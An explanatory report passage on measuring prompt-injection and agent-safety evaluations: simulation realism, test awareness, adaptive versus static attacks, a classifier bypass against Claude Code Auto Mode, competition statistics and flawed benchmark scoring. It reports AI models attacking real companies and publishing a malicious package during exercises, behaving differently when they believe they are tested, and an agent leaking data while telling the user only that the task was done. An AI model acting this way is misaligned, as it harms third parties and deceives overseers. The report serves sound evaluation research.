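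A simulation can still support a claim about a product, but only if it includes the parts the attack depends on, and designers can include only the parts they have thought of. Adding a step that loads images is easy once someone has reported the leak, but few people would have seen a reason to add one before 2023. Simulations are therefore better at measuring known attacks than at discovering new ones, unless the weakness is in a part that isn't simulated. In most simulations the model is real, which may be why OpenAI's automated attacker could find new ways to mislead Atlas without leaving its simulator.

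### When a model takes its situation for a test

A model may recognise that a simulated environment isn't real. Some models write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, which researchers call test awareness. This can distort the results if it changes how the model acts. An agent may look safer than it is because it behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, or more dangerous than it is because it thinks no real people will be harmed. The best evidence from 2026 concerns agents that chose harmful methods on their own during hacking exercises, and it may not apply to agents tricked by hostile text.

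In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. Each began as an exercise in which the model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such exercises.

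The models interpreted their surroundings differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the exercise covered it. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake, though it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has not yet studied as closely.

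In July, Anthropic took the models' statements largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It now considers that a mistake. When its researchers showed Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident separately, the model judged 79% of them to come from real systems, whereas during the incident it had clearly done so for about 1%.

The researchers also reran the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model stopped publishing the package by that route only when a line explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

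Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation were a poor guide to what it would do. They also didn't excuse its behaviour, which a tester might have dismissed as playing along with an exercise but which reached real companies. The reruns have limits too. The longer ones used tool replies invented by another Claude model and started from records in which Mythos 5 had already left the exercise. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, though it has engaged the independent evaluator METR to examine the incidents.

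Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. None of its hacking exercises had combined conflicting clues about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that this time the model had internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models in permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn what they can do. In July 2026 it ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. A configuration error had left the tasks with no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said this pushed the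 models towards more transgressive methods. The 19 instances therefore came from models with reduced safeguards and an apparently impossible task, so they are not an estimate of how agents behave in ordinary use.

Newer Claude models are harder to judge from simulations. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the runs can't show what they would do if they believed the surroundings were real.

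OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. If test awareness rises from one version to the next while the failure rate falls, the falling rate is weaker evidence that the model is safer. However, signs of test awareness don't show that the model behaves better in tests than in use.

Hiding a test from the agent being tested is difficult. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment and took precautions to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

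A more practical check is to vary how realistic the simulation looks and see whether the agent's actions change, as Anthropic did. A vendor could send the same hostile emails to an inbox full of obvious placeholders and to one that closely resembles a real inbox. If the attack success rate is about the same in both, test awareness is less likely to explain the result. If the rates differ, the vendor should publish both.

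## How hard the attackers tried, and how many tries were counted

An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the agent. If none of a tester's attacks work, the agent may be secure, or the attacks may have been too weak to break it. To tell which, a reader needs to know whether the attacker could tailor the attacks to this agent and how many attempts the tester counted.

An attacker writes a static attack in advance and doesn't change it, but revises an adaptive attack after seeing how the target or its defence behaves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

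### Two adaptive attackers with the same budget

Adaptive attacks also differ in strength. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran a tree search and a genetic search on the same 40 tasks from AgentDojo. Both use one language model to rewrite the hostile text and another to score how close each version came to working, and both had about 250 attempts per task. The tree search builds on promising rewrites and drops those that score badly. The genetic search keeps a varied pool of attacks and generates new ones from it.

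| Model behind the agent | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with the defence SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50.0% | 92.5% |

Each rate is rough because it is based on 40 tasks, but the genetic search did better in every configuration the researchers tried. A company selling an agent built on GPT-OSS could report either 50% or 92.5%, using adaptive attacks with the same number of attempts.

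An adaptive attack isn't always stronger than a static one. Against Llama 3.1, one static attack succeeded in 30% of 420 AgentDojo cases, a higher rate than either adaptive attacker achieved on its 40 cases. The comparison is rough because the cases differ. A likely reason for the adaptive attackers' lower rates is that the model rewriting their attacks had only four billion parameters. A vendor that says it tested against adaptive attacks should therefore say which model wrote them, what feedback that model received and how many attempts it was allowed.

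### No successes in 720 attempts

The best-known zero of 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its Auto Mode, a second model, called a classifier, decides whether each action is acceptable, so users no longer approve actions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that this mode would be the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports that the classifier sees the actions the agent requests but not their results, because the results could contain an attack on the classifier.

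Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a prompt injection test. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run ten times per model, for 720 attempts per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as the theft of sensitive data. No attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode. Attacks succeeded in 42 of the 720 attempts (5.83%) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a similar mode of Codex.

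Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then left them unchanged, so Opus 5 faced static attacks. Anthropic states this openly and accurately says that every model in the results faced "unseen attacks". Readers could easily misread that phrase as a sign of a hard test, even though nobody had adjusted the attacks to the newer models.

The test also provides little evidence about Auto Mode itself. With permission checks switched off and no extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in 0.09% of attempts on average. Across three models and 2,160 attempts, that would be two successes, so there were almost no successful attacks for Auto Mode to prevent.

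The classifier missed more in other, more demanding tests from the same announcement. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one harmless request in each session was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 89% of these commands and allowed 11%. Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the testers themselves stopped only 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to attacks designed to find the classifier's weak points, not to ordinary use.

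The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) published a comment, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asking for more independent confirmation. He described an attack through a malicious software package and doubted that any version of Auto Mode could stop it.

### Ten successes in fifteen

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, tested how the zero result would hold up against a targeted attack. In the attack described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), posted on 26 August, a user asks Claude Code to summarise a web page that an attacker controls. In the successful runs, Claude Code ran the attacker's code on the user's computer. The attack is a chain of steps that each look reasonable on their own.

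The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger ran three variants five times each. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* lists three, three and four successes, for a total of 10 out of 15, or 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 85%. The "up to 80%" in the headlines is the most successful variant's four out of five, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 96%. Rehberger acknowledges the small sample and calls the results representative of a motivated attack, "but not comprehensive".

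| | Trajectory Labs | Rehberger |
|---|---|---|
| Where the hostile content sits | Material the agent reads in 72 scenarios | A website the user asks about |
| What the attack was developed for | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode |
| Runs | 72 scenarios, ten times each | Three variants, five times each |
| Successes against Opus 5 | 0 of 720 | 10 of 15 |

These results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The 720 attempts measure how often a fixed collection of attacks works, while Rehberger's 15 measure how reliably one attack works after a skilled person has built it for this target. Rehberger published this attack because it worked, so his 67% isn't the success rate of attacks in general. But it shows that an attack can succeed, so the zero successes in 720 attempts can't mean that attacks are impossible. That interpretation was circulating, and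 Willison noted that a member of Anthropic's staff joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", meaning the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and told him that Auto Mode was working as designed. By his paraphrase, the company regards Auto Mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Crosley adds that Anthropic considers the real barrier to be operating-system isolation and control over what the agent can send to the network. Rehberger recommends much the same. The reply is consistent with the announcement, which had said that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk", but it means that the 0.00% shouldn't persuade anyone to run the agent without isolation.

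A test that reuses attacks collected from another model can report a 0% success rate for a model that people have broken. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition on the platform of the security firm Gray Swan, in which people attacked 13 models. Afterwards, the researchers ran a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If Gray Swan had tested Opus 4.5 with only those attacks, it would have reported 0%, although participants had broken the model about 60 times. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%.

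This also affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks that Trajectory Labs had tuned on a Claude model did better against OpenAI's model than against newer Claude models, which is reasonable evidence that the newer Claude models resist this kind of attack better. It doesn't show how the two products would compare if someone built an attack for each. (The settings differed slightly as well, and OpenAI had released a new version of its approval mode by the time Anthropic published.)

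### What a zero can rule out

Even for the attacks that Trajectory Labs used, the true success rate could be above zero, although none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is very close to 3/n. For 720 attempts, the bound is 0.42%, or about one success in 240 attempts.

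But the attempts weren't independent, because each scenario accounts for ten of them. If all ten always agree, the test has only 72 results and the bound rises to about 4%. For cases in between, statisticians calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and r measures how similar runs of the same scenario are. It is 1 if those runs always agree and 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios.

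| Similarity of runs (r) | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | about 4% |

The test result can't show which row is right, because 720 failures look the same whatever r is. When successes are rare, r is roughly the chance that an attack that worked once will work again on the same scenario. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. Those were older models in different scenarios, but if Auto Mode is similar, r is 0.5 or higher and the bound lies between 2.3% and 4%. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 don't narrow that range much, since those models faced the same 72 scenarios.

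Repeats are also a poor substitute for new scenarios. With r at 0.5, the formula caps the effective sample size for 72 scenarios at 144, no matter how many times Trajectory Labs runs each one.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports another 0% attack success rate for Opus 5, this time across 129 test scenarios for browser agents. If each scenario counts once, a similar calculation gives an upper bound of 2.3%. That is a good result, but it is far from showing that the problem is solved.

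None of these bounds covers Rehberger's attack. They hold only if the tested scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks the agent will face, and attackers have no reason to sample fairly. An attacker can keep looking until something works and then use it on everyone. Running more attempts reduces the error from chance, but no statistical formula can bound how often untested attacks would succeed.

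### One success in many attempts

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 4%, this chance is 34% for ten attempts and 98% for 100. A vendor's report that its agent resists 96% of attacks and a newspaper's report that testers broke it can therefore both be true.

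Both kinds of figure came from a competition that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and the paper reports that participants got models to carry out 100% of the target behaviours, such as leaking another patient's medical records.

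The successes amount to 3.4% of attempts. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each scenario would have received about 1,860 against each model. With that many independent attempts, an attack that works once in 500 tries would succeed at least once in about 98% of the pairs of scenario and model. The 100% figure shows that no model was immune to determined people with plenty of time, but it doesn't distinguish a model that fails once in 20 attempts from one that fails once in 500.

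The paper gives a third figure, an average attack success rate of 12.7%, calculated per user session instead of per attempt. The rate was 27.1% for indirect prompt injections and 5.7% for direct ones. A reader could therefore see 3.4%, 12.7%, 27.1% or 100% given as the result of the same competition.

Gray Swan then turned successful attacks from the competition into a benchmark. With one attack per target behaviour, the tested models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten attacks most failed on nearly all behaviours. These rates are much higher than 3.4% because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model.

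### Are the attempts independent?

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that can be used to check this assumption. A single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

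The prediction is close for ten attempts and far off for 100, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose 8% of attempts succeed against half of the targets and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate is still 4%, but the share of targets breached after 100 attempts levels off near 50%, while the formula predicts 98%. Extrapolating from the success rate for single attempts can therefore exaggerate what a persistent attacker achieves. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts, so testers should measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts and publish the whole curve.

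The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyse, a successor to the one from spring 2025, supports the same conclusion. It lasted three weeks and covered only indirect injections. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. At 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but participants succeeded in 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, since people could choose what to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios. The paper's statement that "all models proved vulnerable" is true of both models but doesn't show this difference.

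The success rate here also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted. Dziemian and colleagues use the rate for all attempts, which better reflects the effort an attack takes, although it counts any unsubmitted success as a failure.

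They also describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants had unusually good information. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. That was a real advantage, but a more skilled attacker with the same information might still succeed more often. The number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of new attacks that worked.

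*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection, lists rounds of Gray Swan's competition in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. It also announces a three-week public contest with large prizes for indirect injections against agent harnesses in real use. Each round tests new models against new attacks. This makes repeated rounds valuable, but it also means that a fall in the attack success rate from one round to the next doesn't by itself show that agents have become safer.

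### One attack counted thousands of times

A high number of successful attacks can make testing look more thorough than it was if many of them are the same attack in different words. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies from their data but kept near-copies. One group contains 63 successful attacks, all from one participant and built on a single template that persuades the agent it is in a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. That shows how widely one idea can work, but the 63 attacks are closer to one attack than to 63 as a sample of what attackers might think of.

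Automated attackers are more likely to repeat themselves, because developers usually train them by rewarding every success. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, it can get more rewards by reusing it on the next task than by looking for another.

He and colleagues examined whether this matters when developers use the attacks to improve an agent. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that were not in either copy's training, and recorded the highest of the three success rates.

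The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its highest rate was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method:

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
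| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of safe runs | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe runs | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

As Zorz (2026) sums up the result in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But two of those three differ by only one or two tasks. Even for 19 against 11, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points if the two results are treated as separate samples. Zorz also notes that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment is good evidence that nearly 3,000 extra attacks brought no clear benefit, but weak evidence that they did harm.

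To test whether repetition was the cause, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack. They then scored how well the techniques collected so far explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. If the attackers had kept finding relevant techniques, the score should have risen throughout training. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages.

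The researchers also built an attacker that earns an extra reward when it succeeds with a new technique. Its collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and gave the best defence. After reinforcement learning, the highest attack success rate was 20%. A large collection is therefore no disadvantage if it is varied. The result fits the idea that variety matters more than volume, but it does not isolate the effect of variety, because the collections also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled them.

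The variety of attacks is hard to measure. PISmith and RL-Hammer were both rewarded for varying their attacks, but only for differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could earn this reward by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant words. *AutoPI* (2026), which introduces another automated attacker, observes that most earlier ones optimise for successes and for few attempts, and don't measure the variety of techniques.

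A vendor that advertises that an agent resisted thousands of attacks should therefore report how many different techniques those attacks used. Suppose an agent withstands 7,000 attacks that reuse 20 techniques, and all attacks with the same technique give the same result. The effective sample size is then 20, and the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 14%, compared with 0.04% for 7,000 independent attacks.

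## How a run is judged to be a failure

Two testers can run the same attacks on the same agent the same number of times and still publish different success rates, because they may define success differently, check for it in different ways, or count different runs in the total.

### Four rates from 200 runs

Suppose a vendor runs a mail assistant 200 times, each time with an email in the inbox telling it to forward the user's bank messages to a stranger. In 100 runs, the assistant reads the email. In 60 of those, it begins to obey, for example by searching the inbox for the bank's name. In 20 of those 60, it forwards the messages and the stranger receives them.

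| | Out of all 200 runs | Out of the 100 runs in which it read the email |
|---|---|---|
| Began to obey | 30% | 60% |
| Sent the messages | 10% | 20% |

All four figures are correct, and the vendor could call any of them the attack success rate. The 10% is how often the attack did damage in this setup. Someone comparing how well two models resist hostile text needs the right-hand column, because an assistant that opens fewer emails looks safer in the left-hand column.

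Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on threats to agents, and 66 of them have an attack success rate or something equivalent as their headline result. "Denominators are often different or unstated", they write, and the numerators vary as well. The main variants they found count a success when:

- the agent retrieves the planted text (retrieval rate);
- a malicious record enters the agent's memory, whether or not the agent acts on it (injection success rate);
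- the agent starts on the attacker's task (intermediate rate);
- the attacker's goal is complete (end-to-end rate);
- any one of several versions of a prompt works (ensemble rate);
- the agent fails to refuse (non-denial rate).

The AgentPoison attack had a retrieval rate of 81.2% but an end-to-end rate of 62.6%. Two other papers each report an average of 84.30%, but for different events in different sets of tests. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on multi-agent security, recommends defining the event that counts and including the unit in the metric's name, as in "per-message" or "per-run" attack success rate.

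### Runs in which the agent never meets the attack

Testers disagree about what to do with the 100 runs in which the assistant never read the email. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, drops runs in which the agent was not capable enough to reach the hostile text, because counting them would make an incompetent agent look safe. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) labels such runs inconclusive, unless the agent avoided the attack and warned the user about it, which counts as a successful defence.

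In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report the attack success rate both over all attacks and over only the attacks the agent met. They planted attacks in three existing benchmarks of useful work and tested several defences. One defence, CaMeL, makes the agent write its whole plan before it reads any outside data. On the benchmark of command-line tasks, CaMeL's attack success rate over all attacks was 0%. But no attack reached the point where the agent should have met it, so the rate over attacks met is zero divided by zero. The researchers say the 0% partly reflects how they connected CaMeL to the benchmark.

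A second defence, Meta-SecAlign, is a model trained to keep outside text apart from the user's instructions. On a benchmark of everyday apps, its agent encountered only four attacks, one of which succeeded, for a success rate of 25%. Under another defence, the agent encountered 48 attacks from the same set, so the full set has at least 48 attacks and Meta-SecAlign's rate over all of them is at most about 2%. Neither rate is very informative, because the 25% is based on four cases and the 2% mostly reflects an agent that didn't get far enough to be attacked.

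### "Security by incompetence"

The difference between starting an attack and finishing it can be just as large. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, tests web agents on working copies of the programming site GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. The attacker can post like any other user but can't alter the sites. In one case, the user asks the agent to upvote a post, and a planted link leads the agent to the account settings, with instructions to replace the user's email address.

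A language model read the record of each run and decided whether the attack had diverted the agent from its task. A program then checked the final state of the site to see whether the attacker had got what they wanted. Each rate below covers 84 test cases, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Started the attack | Completed it | Completed, out of those started |
|---|---|---|---|
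| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |

Evtimov and colleagues call it "security by incompetence" when an agent obeys the attacker but isn't capable enough to finish the attack. When they reviewed one set of GPT-4o's runs by hand, they found that it often clicked on something irrelevant or went back to the user's request.

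Counting attacks started instead of attacks completed changes which attack looks stronger. Against o1, hostile instructions hidden in a link started an attack in 97.6% of cases and completed it in 9.5%. Plain-text instructions started an attack less often (73.8%) but completed it more often (23.8%).

This kind of protection weakens as models improve. The completion rate is the start rate multiplied by the share of started attacks that the agent finishes, and more capable models finish a larger share. If a successor to o1 started only 30% of the attacks but finished 90% of those, its vendor could truthfully announce that the start rate had fallen by almost two thirds, even though the completion rate had risen from 16.7% to 27%.

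*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on 19 models doing command-line work. A model judge decided whether the hostile text had influenced the agent, and programmed checks looked for concrete results, such as altered credentials. For the old GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 16.8% by the judge and 7.5% by the checks. For GPT-5, the two rates were almost equal, at 26.3% and 25.8%, which suggests that when GPT-5 went along with an attack, it usually carried it out.

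GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern. The checks gave it a higher rate (19.6%) than the judge did (12.6%), so they can't simply be counting the completed part of what the judge counted. This also makes it hard to say whether GPT-5.4 is safer than GPT-3.5-Turbo, since it is safer by the judge's rates but not by the checks' rates. Incompetence can also come from the test's budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate from the judge, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit had cut its runs short.

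Some researchers avoid the problem by counting every started attack as a success. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this with WASP, "erring on the side of caution". The start rate overstates the damage a present-day agent would do, but it is less likely to give false reassurance about later agents. It still has a weakness in WASP, where one of the user's tasks is to post a fixed comment on an issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, and so without encountering the attack placed there. The paper's stronger version of the task makes the comment depend on what the description says.

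### An audit of one benchmark's scoring

In September 2026 an independent researcher published an audit of a prompt injection benchmark whose scores were wrong. The audit, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026), describes four types of defect that are hard to notice because each produces a believable score.

The first problem was that the harness never inserted 39 of the 43 attacks into the runs that were supposed to test them. It inserted the hostile text only if a description field exactly matched one of four phrases, and otherwise left it out without warning. The runs with no hostile text were still counted as attacks.

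The second defect was that the benchmark recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the agent used it for. In one of Shaw's scenarios, the user asks the agent to check a list of suppliers against a database. A hidden comment in the list tells the agent to look up the suppliers' bank details and email them to an outsider. An agent that ignores the comment still has to query the database to check the list, and a rule like this can mark it as compromised for that query alone.

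The benchmark also counted failures against defences that hadn't caused them. All scenarios shared a handful of files and emails, so many harmless tasks failed because the file they needed didn't exist. The scoring treated these failures as "false rejections", meaning legitimate work that the defence had blocked. Shaw noticed that even agents with no defence had a high rate of false rejections.

Finally, the benchmark saved only overall percentages. Without a record of what the agent did in each run, nobody reading the results could have found the other three defects.

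Shaw's explanation is that the benchmark checked only whether a scenario could run. A scenario is a valid test only if the hostile text reaches the agent, the user's task is possible, and the rule for success is triggered by the attacker's action but not by legitimate ones. Shaw built a new harness that does not start if it detects a scenario that fails any of these conditions, then scored the same saved runs under both the old and new rules.

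| Defect | Old scoring | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Success judged by the tool's name (258 attack runs) | 21.7% attack success | 1.2% |
| Unrelated failures blamed on the defence (282 harmless runs) | 10.3% false rejections | 6.7% |
| Hostile text not delivered (43 attacks) | 4 delivered | 43 delivered |

Only the first two rows compare identical runs. Rescoring can't correct the delivery defect, since nobody knows what an agent would have done with text it never received. The rule about tool names caused by far the largest error, raising the count of successful attacks from three to 56.

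The audit overturned an earlier conclusion about Gemma 4 12B, a small open model. The earlier report attributed the model's 100% false-rejection rate to a "tool-binding barrier", meaning that the model couldn't use tools properly. With the right files in place, Gemma used the tools correctly in all ten simple tasks. Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, couldn't use the tools and failed all ten, so Shaw lists its security as unmeasurable.

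The largest correction is to Llama 3.1 8B, whose attack success rate fell from 62.8% to zero. The zero comes from new runs with different attacks, unlike the figures in the first two rows. The model read the hostile text in 41 of the 43 cases and never obeyed it. This is good evidence against the 62.8% figure, but the attacks were static and fairly subtle, and zero successes in 43 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of 7%. Shaw does not claim that the model is safe.

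The corrected 1.2% may be slightly too low. The new rule checks for specific actions, such as an email to an address that contains a certain word, so an agent that leaked the same data by another route would pass. The audit also covers only one benchmark, which Shaw doesn't name, so it doesn't show how common these defects are. Agent Security Bench, which also scores by tool, counts a harmful call as a successful attack even if the agent also refuses. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), between 5% and 28% of the successes it records include a refusal. Those runs should count as failures only if the call alone does the harm, as a payment would.

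### Programs, models and people as judges

The simplest way to judge a run is to have a program search the agent's output for a piece of text, such as the attacker's address. String matching takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. However, it counts a run as a failure even if the agent quotes the address only to warn the user, and it misses a leak if the agent rewords the secret. While one attack for *MetaPI* was being prepared, some agents copied a hostile command into a file as a comment but never ran it. A search for the command would have recorded these runs as successful attacks.

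A state check is based on what changed during the run, such as whether an email was sent or a file was created, rather than on what the agent wrote. These changes are usually the best evidence of harm, and WASP uses them to determine whether an attack is complete. But a state check covers only the changes its designer listed, and sometimes the agent would have made one of them even without the attack.

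A model judge reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent followed the attacker's instructions. It can recognise a reworded leak or an attack that the agent began and then abandoned. In *INFUSE*, the model judge and the programmed checks disagreed on 10.8% of runs. The judge alone counted the attack as successful in 3,367 runs, and the checks alone did so in 1,022. The researchers read 50 of the disagreements. When only the judge counted a success, the agent had typically begun to comply but had not produced the result the checks test for. When only the checks counted one, the agent had usually done something ordinary, such as writing a file, that happened to fit the pattern.

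Three people labelled a sample of 219 runs, without seeing the judge's verdicts, to measure how often it was wrong. They mostly agreed with one another. Compared with their majority view, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 40% of the runs in which the agent had complied, and 29% of the runs it flagged were false alarms. A committee of three small models from different companies, deciding by majority, missed 5%, with 7% false alarms. The average attack success rate of 19.6% in the paper's summary is based on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts alone.

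The judge's overall rate hides how poor it was, because its two kinds of error partly cancelled out. It flagged 23.7% of the sample and the people 27.9%, which looks like a modest difference until one checks whether they flagged the same runs. (The researchers had deliberately included 100 runs on which the committee was divided, so the sample is harder than the full collection.)

Researchers test the other methods against human review, but nobody can read 40,000 runs, and reviewers need the full record of each run. In Shaw's tests of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, one attack out of 43 succeeded. The agent sent the data to the attacker and told the user only that the task was done. A person or model that saw only that reply would have marked the run as safe.

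A large test can sensibly use state checks wherever the harm leaves a definite trace, a model judge for the other runs, and human review of a random sample of both. The sample needs to include runs that the judge rated safe, because reviewing only the reported successful attacks would catch false alarms but not missed attacks.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A reviewed sample also makes it possible to correct the published rate. Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The rate it reports is then:

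observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × false-positive rate

A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would report an attack success rate of 9.25% when the true rate is 5%. In 2,000 runs, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 real successes and wrongly flag 95 of the 1,900 harmless runs, so more than half of its 185 reported successes would be false. It would report a 5% success rate even if no attack worked. When attacks rarely work, harmless runs are so much more common that even a small false-positive rate can produce more false successes than real ones.

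Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true = (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

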